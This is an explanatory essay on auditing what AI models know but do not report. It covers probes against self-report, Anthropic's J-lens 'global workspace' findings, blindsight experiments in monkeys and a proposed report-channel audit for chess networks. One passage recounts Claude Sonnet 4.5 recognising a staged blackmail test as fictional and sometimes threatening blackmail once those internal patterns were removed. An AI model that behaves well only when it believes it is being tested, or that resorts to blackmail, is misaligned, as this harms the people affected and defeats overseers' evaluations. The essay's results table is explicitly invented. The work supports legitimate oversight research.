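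With gaps of 256 tokens, a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word on 74 percent of these errors. Chance was about 2 percent, because there were about 50 possible words. The comparison includes only trials the model got wrong, which normally exaggerates a probe's advantage. That explains little of the difference here, because Qwen's accuracy had already collapsed at this distance.

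Karim and colleagues measure the difference between present and used information with a ratio they call routing efficiency:

information about the right word in the answer / information about it in the internal activity.

A probe's accuracy sets a minimum for the denominator, the information in the network's activity. If all 50 words are equally likely, a probe can be right 74 percent of the time only if the activity contains at least 3.35 of the 5.64 bits needed to identify the word. When the model's answers contain almost none of this information, the ratio is close to zero.

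The researchers also repeated the right value every 128 tokens near the question. With gaps of 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model could follow the question. The result doesn't show that the model could have used the information the probe found, because the repetitions gave it new copies of the value.

In this task the probe was clearly more sensitive than the model's answers, and an auditor who relied on those answers would have missed information present in the model's activity. But the missing word was in the prompt, so the result may not apply to something a model learned in training.

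### Changes that models do not report

Ferrara altered part of a network's activity on some trials but not on others, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The experiments covered eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. In an equivalence test, any advantage over guessing was below 0.0015.

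Linear probes did much better. At the point of the change, they distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 75.0 percent accuracy in one model and 95.8 percent in another, and none of 200 refits with shuffled labels did as well. In every later layer that Ferrara tested, the probes made no errors on new trials.

The later layers cannot have created information about the change. They may have gathered it from several positions in the text, or put it in a form that a linear probe can detect more easily. The 75 percent score therefore understated what information the network held, which is a reason not to treat a low probe score as evidence that the information is absent.

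As a check on the method, a model trained to report such changes was tested on patterns that had not appeared in its training. It correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, so the questions and scoring can detect correct reports. But the training may have created a connection between activity and answer that ordinary models lack.

The models' answers may also have hidden some sensitivity. If their answers had varied like coin tosses, 11,216 pairs could not have set a limit as tight as 0.0015. This suggests that most models gave the same answer with and without the change nearly every time, as a patient with an extreme response criterion would. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes/no answer on every usable trial, but it was less confident when Ferrara had altered its activity, and its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an area of 0.647.

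The probe was again the better detector. However, ordinary training does not reward a model for noticing that someone has tampered with its activity. Training on reviewers' decisions would reward the transit model for using information about reviewers, so Ferrara's result is weak evidence of how often such information would go unused.

### When a model's answer beats the probe

In the third study, the model's own answers were more accurate than any probe. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and another from rewards for leaving the ingredients out. When asked which ingredients they would choose for a dish, both versions avoided all five about 90 percent of the time, up from 4 percent before training.

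Agarwal then trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, which of the five ingredients it would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8 percent of the time on 100 new dishes. Always giving the more common answer would be right 65.0 percent of the time. But the model nearly always left out heavy cream and usually kept garlic, and someone who knew only these tendencies would be right 77.4 percent of the time. The probe improved on that by only 6.4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar.

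When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy. The model may have been starting a recipe rather than reporting on its own behavior, because it can list ingredients in the same way as it begins a recipe. When asked what it would avoid, the model trained on corrected recipes listed an average of 0.16 of the five ingredients, and the one trained by rewards listed 0.07. The untrained model listed 0.48.

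These low scores may not show a lack of self-knowledge either. To name garlic as something it avoids, a model has to write "garlic", which its training discouraged. Both versions also became much less likely to mention the banned ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. Agarwal concludes that the model learned from the rewards to suppress certain words in any context.

A probe is therefore not necessarily a more sensitive test than the model's answers. Its score depends on the layer, the number of examples and the kind of classifier. In Agarwal's study, linear probes scored from 9.0 points below the habit-based prediction to 4.2 points above it. An auditor who had probed only the last layer would have found no sign of the information, although the model's answers contained it.

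### Patterns that are ready to become words

Instead of looking for one property at a time, Anthropic researchers tried to identify everything a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no labelled examples. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in activity would affect the network's final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the J-lens is

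word scores = W J h,

where W is the network's own last step, which turns activity into a score for each token. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

A high score for "spider" means that activity of this kind tends to make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to use a word from an effect that occurs in only one text.

The method gives every token its own pattern of activity. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, and accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activity.

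Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" scored high just before the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". In another, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the question or the answer.

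The researchers also tested whether any pattern that represents a concept would have the same effect. They found such patterns by averaging activity over suitable prompts, without using the J-lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. A swap counted as successful for naming if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers, and for two-step questions, such as the one about the spider, if the new answer ranked first.

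| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens patterns for the words | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a concept's pattern in the naming test and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the other test. An auditor could therefore read the rest of the pattern with an accurate probe and still learn little about what the model can report.

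The naming result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose these patterns for their effect on words. The two-step result is better evidence, since the model used the concept to work something out without having to name it.

### What runs without these patterns

To find tasks that don't depend on the J-space, the researchers gave the model passages without naming their language. When the passage was in Spanish and they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages. The intervention produced a dissociation in which the model's performance depended on the real language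 but its report did not.

Another experiment used text with lines of a regular width. To continue the text, the model had to track how many characters each line contained. While it did so, numbers were almost absent from the J-lens scores, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it ended a line. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the scores, and the same swap changed an answer from 46 to 65.

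Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Under the strongest ablation, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries and sonnets. It handled mathematics problems better when it could write out the steps, which suggests that written notes can partly replace the J-space.

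These results may explain Ferrara's. If an alteration falls mostly outside the patterns that a model can put into words, a probe may detect it even though the model does not report it. Researchers could test this by repeating Ferrara's experiment with alterations of equal size inside and outside the J-space, but they would first have to show that the smaller models have a similar structure.

### The commentaries

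The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared channel that makes it available to all these processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the J-space findings "a landmark in consciousness research". They see parallels between the J-space and the global workspace in its role in report, its limited capacity and the way many parts of the network use the same pattern.

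Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the human workspace and Claude's J-space. Loops in the brain sustain information in the workspace, while a language model's layers run once, in order, for each token. Information enters the human workspace suddenly, and they wanted stronger evidence that this also happens in Claude. Anthropic's team then mixed two countries' names in a single input. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether the limits on the J-space resemble those on the human workspace.

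At their suggestion, the researchers ran a test modelled on Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion instructions. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but made it name France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the pattern from later layers made the model less likely to name France under both instructions. The earlier pattern therefore seems to matter for withholding an answer but not for giving it. The test concerned something implied by the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model can withhold what it learned in training.

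Anthropic also invited and published the other commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Butlin and colleagues accept that some of Claude's internal patterns are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, but they are less sure that these patterns form a single system. Different patterns might become available through unrelated mechanisms and look alike because the J-lens selects whatever affects words.

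Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Exchanging patterns had a weak effect on what the model reported. They reproduced the results for translation but not those for poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

With two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. If the patterns for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" may change the answer directly, without any intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation for that model. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He expects the J-lens to be more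 useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them, and thinks it will produce many false positives.

### Is this a measure of reportability?

The J-lens comes closer than a probe to measuring reportability, but it captures only what a model is ready to say at a given moment. Line lengths did not appear in its scores until someone asked about them, and the model could then report them. A model may therefore still be able to answer a question about something the J-lens does not detect.

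A positive result doesn't show that the model will mention what was found, either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" scored high before the model had written anything. When researchers removed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had not done before. The researchers suggest that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda objects that removing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write such words, which alone could change how its reply develops.

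The method also has gaps that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It scores single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to express. It can show that "reviewer" and "tired" are both active, but not that the model connects them. It finds little in the first third of the network, and nobody knows whether this reflects the model or a weakness of the method.

For a transit model that can also answer in words, the J-lens could help an auditor tell whether a failed answer leaves out something the model could have stated. If "reviewer" and "tired" score high while the model draws a plan, and it then answers that it knows nothing about reviewers, it is probably leaving something out. If no such words appear, the auditor should still ask, since a question may bring the information into the J-space.

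The J-lens is most likely to miss the knowledge that matters most here. After training on thousands of approvals and rejections, the model may draw tidy maps as automatically as Claude continued the Spanish passage. If so, it might have nothing about reviewers ready to put into words, and only its plans would show the influence of their decisions.

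## How would one audit a model that has no language?

Many domain-restricted models output only chess moves, molecules or numbers. They fail every verbal test regardless of what they know, so an auditor has to give them some way to report before a failure to report can be informative. Psychologists met this problem when they asked whether monkeys have blindsight. As *Dissociation of visual localization and visual detection in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* notes, researchers distinguish conscious from unconscious processing mainly by what people say, but monkeys can't report verbally that they saw nothing.

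### Teaching monkeys to answer "no light"

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published a solution in 1995. Their monkeys, like G.Y., had damage to the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, a monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen, a light flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where the light had been. The monkeys succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even when the light fell in the half of the visual field affected by the damage.

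The second task included blank trials with no light, on which the monkeys were supposed to touch a large white square to signal "no light". Weiskrantz reports that Cowey and Stoerig taught this response using only the intact half of the visual field, then flashed occasional lights in the damaged half. The monkeys consistently responded "no light". Allen-Hermanson finds this puzzling, because touching the light would still have earned a reward and the first task had shown that they could do it.

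A follow-up, *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), reports that all three monkeys treated even a bright light in the damaged half as a blank trial. When lights appeared on both sides at once, two of the three consistently responded as if only the light in the intact half had appeared.

The experiment is informative because Cowey and Stoerig first taught the monkeys what the response meant, using lights they could certainly see, and only then used it to test lights in the damaged half. If the researchers had rewarded the monkeys for answering "no light" to those lights, the answers would have shown only what the monkeys had learned to do. If they had trained the monkeys to report those lights, they might have created an ability the monkeys had lacked, as may have happened when Ferrara trained a model to report changes in its own activity.

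An auditor can apply the same principle by building a report channel, which is a response whose meaning is fixed by training. The auditor should train the response on facts that the model certainly has available, then test it on the knowledge in question without ever training it on the answer.

### Did the monkeys overlook the lights?

Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that the monkeys might have seen the lights in the first task but overlooked them in the second. In the first task, a monkey only had to remember to touch whatever flashed. In the second, it also had to remember what to do if nothing flashed. Kelly and Mole argued that this extra load on memory could narrow the monkeys' attention.

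Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments did not establish blindsight on their own, though he considers it the best explanation. He doubts that damage to the visual cortex would cause a problem with working memory. He calls for an experiment to settle the matter, in which monkeys perform two tasks in response to the same stimulus.

Yoshida and Isa came close to this by using identical lights for both tasks in a single session. Their two monkeys responded by moving their eyes. In the forced-choice task, the monkeys looked at the correct one of two positions on 93.8 and 92.4 percent of trials. Some of these successes must have been lucky guesses. If a monkey that misses the light guesses correctly half the time, the first monkey detected the light on

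2 × 0.938 − 1 = 0.876

of the trials, or 87.6 percent. The same calculation gives 84.8 percent for the second monkey. In the yes/no task, where the monkeys had to keep their eyes still if there was no light, they looked at the light on only 50.6 and 58.3 percent of the trials that had one.

Yoshida and Isa repeated both tasks with faint lights in the intact half of the visual field. Forced-choice performance predicted detection on 66.6 and 82.4 percent of trials, and the actual rates were 70.0 and 83.9 percent. Making lights hard to see is therefore not enough to produce a gap between the two tasks. Kelly and Mole could still reply that the yes/no task's extra demands impair performance more when the visual system is damaged.

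A later experiment shows why "no light" responses mean little without blank trials for comparison. *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* used the original procedure with high-contrast striped patches. The monkeys located most targets in the damaged half of the visual field, but when they responded on blank trials, they almost always touched a position in that half as well. Their default answer had changed from "nothing there" to "something there". Neither default shows whether an animal can report a target, just as saying "no" every time doesn't show whether a person can.

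Rewards can also shift which answer a subject tends to give. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys leaned towards "yes" for lights in the damaged half, whereas G.Y. leans towards "no". The researchers point out that a monkey makes whichever response is likely to earn juice, while G.Y. describes his experience. They also note that his bias disappeared when he was asked to guess. Changing how often a light appeared also changed how readily the monkeys answered "yes", but this bias did not explain the gap between the two tasks.

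### What a chess network learns about players

A network trained only on chess moves is a good subject for such an audit because there is already evidence that it estimates the players' skill. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* reports that a probe classified players as weak or strong with 90.5 percent accuracy in the larger of two networks trained on 16 million online games. Accuracy was 69.3 percent in a network of the same design with random weights.

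Karvonen then tested whether the network used this information. He averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a small amount of the resulting pattern should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make the network predict those of weaker players. The table shows the network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program, with a draw counting as half a win.

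| Start of the game | No change | Pattern added | Pattern subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The improvement after random moves is the best evidence, because almost any disturbance could make a network play worse but few would make it play much better. When Karvonen applied the probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, it classed 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. The network seems to have played badly partly because it was predicting the moves of players who had started badly.

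These results don't show whether the pattern represents each player's strength or the general standard of the game, because online chess sites usually pair players of similar strength. An auditor could check this with games between unequal opponents. If the network predicts good moves from one side and mistakes from the other, it must have separate estimates for the two players.

A more recent paper, *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a chess network that receives a skill rating as part of its input. It examined more than a million positions in which the network chose a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. Retraining only the network's final layer raised its accuracy at finding the best move from 14.4 to 82.8 percent at ratings below 1200.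 The network's activity therefore contained more information than its weak play showed.

However, the researchers trained the new final layer on the best moves, so its success, like a probe's, does not show that the original network could have used the information at the low setting. Strengthening features related to the relevant concepts, without retraining the final layer, had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for random features.

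The skill setting can also change which layers matter. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measured which layers a chess network depended on to find forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. As the skill rating rose, the network depended more on deeper layers, with the largest shifts at the lowest ratings. An auditor who disabled only one layer might miss knowledge that the network uses in another.

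### Designing the audit

None of these studies gave a network a way to report its estimate of the players. Here is how an auditor could test whether a chess network can report such an estimate.

To test performance, the auditor finds chess positions that strong and weak players reached by different moves, and compares the probabilities the network gives to the best next move. The board is the same, so any difference must come from the record of earlier moves. To rule out differences in opening habits, the auditor can edit a record without changing the final position. For example, White moves the queen to a square where Black can capture it, Black moves a knight instead, and then both pieces return to their original squares. If the network then gives worse moves a higher probability, it is treating the mistakes as a sign of weak players.

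The auditor gives the network a report channel by adding three symbols to its output, meaning "first", "second" and "no difference". Each trial contains three records of chess games. The first two are samples that may differ in one feature, and the network must indicate which sample the third record matches on that feature. If White has castled in the first sample and the third record but not in the second sample, the answer is "first". Other trials depend on whether a rook has been lost or a king is in check. If the samples do not differ in any of these features, the answer is "no difference".

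Facts about the board are suitable for training because the network certainly encodes them. Karvonen's probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares. The network also uses this information. When Karvonen deleted a piece from its internal board, 92 percent of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5 percent without the deletion. The network's input can hold about 92 turns, enough for three records of 25 turns each. For a transit model, the auditor could use facts such as whether a line crosses a river.

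All the players in the training trials should be equally strong, so that the network learns neither to report differences in strength nor to ignore them. The auditor should also leave another fact out of the training, such as whether the queens are still on the board, and test the network on that fact before testing it on strength. A small network may be unable to learn such a general comparison. If it can't report the fact about the queens, the auditor can conclude nothing from its failure to report the players' strength.

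The test pairs a sample by strong players with one by weak players, matched on the facts used in training. Blank trials pair two samples by players of equal strength. To check whether the network is merely cautious about reporting a difference, the auditor can vary how often "no difference" is correct, as Yoshida and Isa did, but only in trials about the board.

In the forced-choice test, the auditor ignores the probability of "no difference" and checks which of the other two symbols is more probable, balancing the order of the samples. The auditor can read both results from the same output, which meets Allen-Hermanson's demand for two measures of one stimulus. This is an advantage over testing monkeys, which have to do two tasks that may differ in their demands on attention.

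An auditor can use behaviour to gauge the confidence of a network that can't rate it in words. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* describes monkeys that searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, while a visual cue signalled success. They learned from the cue even when it appeared in the damaged half of their visual field, but they kept searching afterwards, whereas they stopped when it appeared in the intact half. The researchers suggest that the monkeys were less confident of having found the area when the cue appeared in the damaged half. For the chess network, the auditor can add symbols for "sure" and "unsure", train the network to use them on its right and wrong answers about the board, and then have it use them after its choices about strength.

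An **exclusion** test checks whether the network can ignore the players' strength when instructed to. Since this network can't be instructed in words, the auditor can teach it a "best move" symbol, after which it must output the best move rather than the move a person would probably play. The training uses only games by players of middling strength. The auditor then puts the symbol after game records by strong and weak players that lead to the same position. The players' strength is irrelevant to the best move, so any remaining difference in the network's output is an influence it has failed to exclude. This test would not work on Maia-2, even though its rating input resembles such an instruction, because Maia-2 receives only the current board and has no record of earlier moves to ignore.

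The auditor trains a probe to estimate the players' strength from the network's activity, then removes the information the probe uses (ablation) and repeats the performance test. The probe's success does not count as a report because the probe, unlike the report channel, is trained on the right answers. A useful comparison is a network trained on randomly generated legal games, which can learn the board but nothing about human players.

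The outside observer is a simple classifier that receives the same three records and makes the same forced choices, using only surface features such as the numbers of checks and captures. Its score shows how accurate the choices can be without a deeper estimate of the players' strength.

### One failed report, two verdicts

Suppose an auditor tests two networks. Network X learned from games between players of every level. Network Y learned only from games between intermediate players, because its developer hoped to keep it from learning about differences in skill. The results in the following table are invented.

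| Test | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: probability of the best move after strong / weak players' records | 52% / 38% | 46% / 45% |
| Report: accuracy on the queens, the fact kept out of training | 91% | 90% |
| Report: "no difference" when the samples differ in strength / are equal | 96% / 97% | 97% / 97% |
| Forced choice, 2,000 trials (guessing gives 50%) | 71% | 51% |
| Confidence: forced-choice accuracy when "sure" / "unsure" | 72% / 70% | 51% / 51% |
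| Exclusion: probability of the best move after strong / weak players' records | 66% / 55% | 60% / 60% |
| Probe accuracy (70% on the network trained on random games) | 89% | 71% |
| Performance gap before / after ablation | 14 points / 3 points | 1 point / 1 point |
| Outside observer's accuracy on the same forced choices | 58% | 58% |

Both networks nearly always answer "no difference", about as often when the samples differ in strength as when they don't. From these answers alone, X and Y would look equally ignorant. The report channel works, since both networks used it correctly for the fact about the queens.

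The other tests distinguish between them. X chooses the right sample 71 percent of the time, well above both guessing and the outside observer, so surface features alone are unlikely to explain its success. Its confidence is almost unrelated to whether it is right. The "best move" symbol improves X's moves after both kinds of record, so the symbol works, but 11 of the 14 points of difference remain. Ablation removes most of the difference. If removing random patterns of the same size does not, X's moves depend on something the probe reads.

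A strict response criterion could still explain X's failure to report. Suppose the auditor makes "no difference" a less common answer in the trials about the board, and X's use of that answer then falls to 60 percent of the trials about strength. If the figure is 60 percent for both equal and unequal samples, X has become more willing to report a difference but no better at detecting one. If it is 75 percent for equal samples and 45 percent for unequal ones, X could report the information all along but had been using too strict a criterion.

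Y shows no sign of the knowledge in any test. It scored 51 percent over 2,000 trials, so its true accuracy is unlikely to be above about 53 percent. The games held enough information to do better, because the outside observer scored 58 percent on them. The tests can also detect this kind of knowledge, since they detected it in X. The probe's accuracy on Y is close to its accuracy on the network that never saw a human game.

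An auditor can't replace everything that language provides. A person who fails a specific question may still volunteer something the experimenter never thought to ask about, but the auditor of a chess network learns only from the comparisons they have set up. The auditor also can't ask the network whether a choice rested on a rule or on intuition. Training it to output symbols for those answers would require cases where the auditor already knew the basis of its choice, and such cases are hard to find.

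The strongest conclusion about X is that it has information about the players' strength that affects its moves and forced choices, but did not report that information through a channel that worked for another fact. X might be able to report it through a different channel, and the results are not evidence that X was concealing anything. They also do not show that X represents players as people, since an estimate of how many mistakes to expect from each side could produce the same results.

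The strongest conclusion about Y is that, in games like these, any information it has about player strength is too weak to raise its choices above about 53 percent. Y might still have learned other things about its players, such as which threats people tend to overlook. That knowledge could differ little between strong and weak players, and none of these tests would detect it.
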